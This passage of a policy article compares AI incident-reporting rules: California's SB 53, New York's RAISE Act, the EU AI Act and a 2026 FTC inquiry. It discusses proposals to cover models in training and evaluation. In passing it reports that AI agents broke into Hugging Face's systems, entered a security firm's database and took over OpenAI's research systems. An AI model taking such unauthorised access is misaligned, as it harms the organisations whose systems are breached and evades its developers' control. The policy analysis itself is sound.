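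New York has copied most of this. Its amended RAISE Act uses the same four definitions and the same wording about evaluations, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for any of the 2026 incidents. The main difference is that California gives developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, while New York will give them 72 hours after they have good reason to believe that one has occurred. Both require notice within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

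The 2026 disclosures show how much the deadline could matter if the definitions were broader. OpenAI announced its role in the attack a day after discovering it, which would have met either deadline. Anthropic had identified its three July cases by 24 July and published them six days later, soon enough for California but not for New York. Google had known about its cases since July and confirmed them on 18 September, at least seven weeks later. The deadlines apply to reports to a state agency rather than public announcements, so a company could meet them without the public learning anything. SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

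New York's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to write rules, which California's office lacks, so it might be able to clarify the wording about evaluations without a new law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* presents reporting as a way for the government to notice when dangerous new capabilities emerge. The Hugging Face attack revealed that kind of capability, but a definition based mainly on deaths and billion-dollar losses makes it easy to leave such an event unreported.

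### Europe's rules and the federal inquiry

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also defines a serious incident mainly by its results. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The threshold is lower than California's because it doesn't require dozens of victims or a billion dollars in damage. The theft of Hugging Face's private code and data might count as serious harm to property, though that isn't obvious.

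The Act is more restrictive about which models it covers. It generally exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption applies to a laboratory test that reaches the real world by accident. The internal-only model that led the attack was never on the market, so it is doubtful that the Act covers it. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so the case for reporting its smaller part in the attack is stronger. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules, notes that the deadlines for reporting qualifying incidents under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models depend on severity.

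The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry. Curi (2026) reported on 15 October in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

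Tests of unreleased models can matter to a consumer agency such as the FTC because companies may draw on them to make claims about their products. Anthropic did so when it said that its deployed safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The FTC can act against companies whose claims to customers about product safety are deceptive. A subpoena is only a demand for information, and the FTC has not announced a finding that either company broke the law.

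### Proposals for a broader definition

OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI made the request in August, 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of attacks by agents. OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. The company's proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

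This proposal would be a major improvement because it would cover the Hugging Face attack and Mythos 5's entry into a security company's database, regardless of what the runs were for. The word "could" might also extend it to some failed attempts. But the proposal is limited to confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that deleted someone's files or took over a website without reading anything confidential. It would also exclude the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around internal controls.

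Researchers have also argued for collecting more information. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53's first year, concluded that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents as events that "did or could have caused harm", which includes near misses. It compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the degree to which a risk has materialised as one of the main choices in designing one. SB 53's reporting requirements mostly apply only after extreme harm has occurred. If near misses had also been collected, the message board discovered in May could have served as a warning.

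A broader rule would make the serious cases hard to find, because developers run huge numbers of tests and an agency would receive a report each time an agent looked up an answer. One workable threshold would be unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, with a lighter procedure for failed attempts. That would include the intrusions at Irregular and Hugging Face but leave out Kimi K3's use of a permitted website.

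California's expert group recommended on 18 November that the state expand incident reporting and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law. A new definition of an incident could still distinguish tests from products. SB 53 already requires the state's reporting form to record whether an incident involved internal use. The form could also record whether the model was in training, in a test or in a product, and which safeguards were on. Officials could then analyse the cases separately without excluding any from the start.
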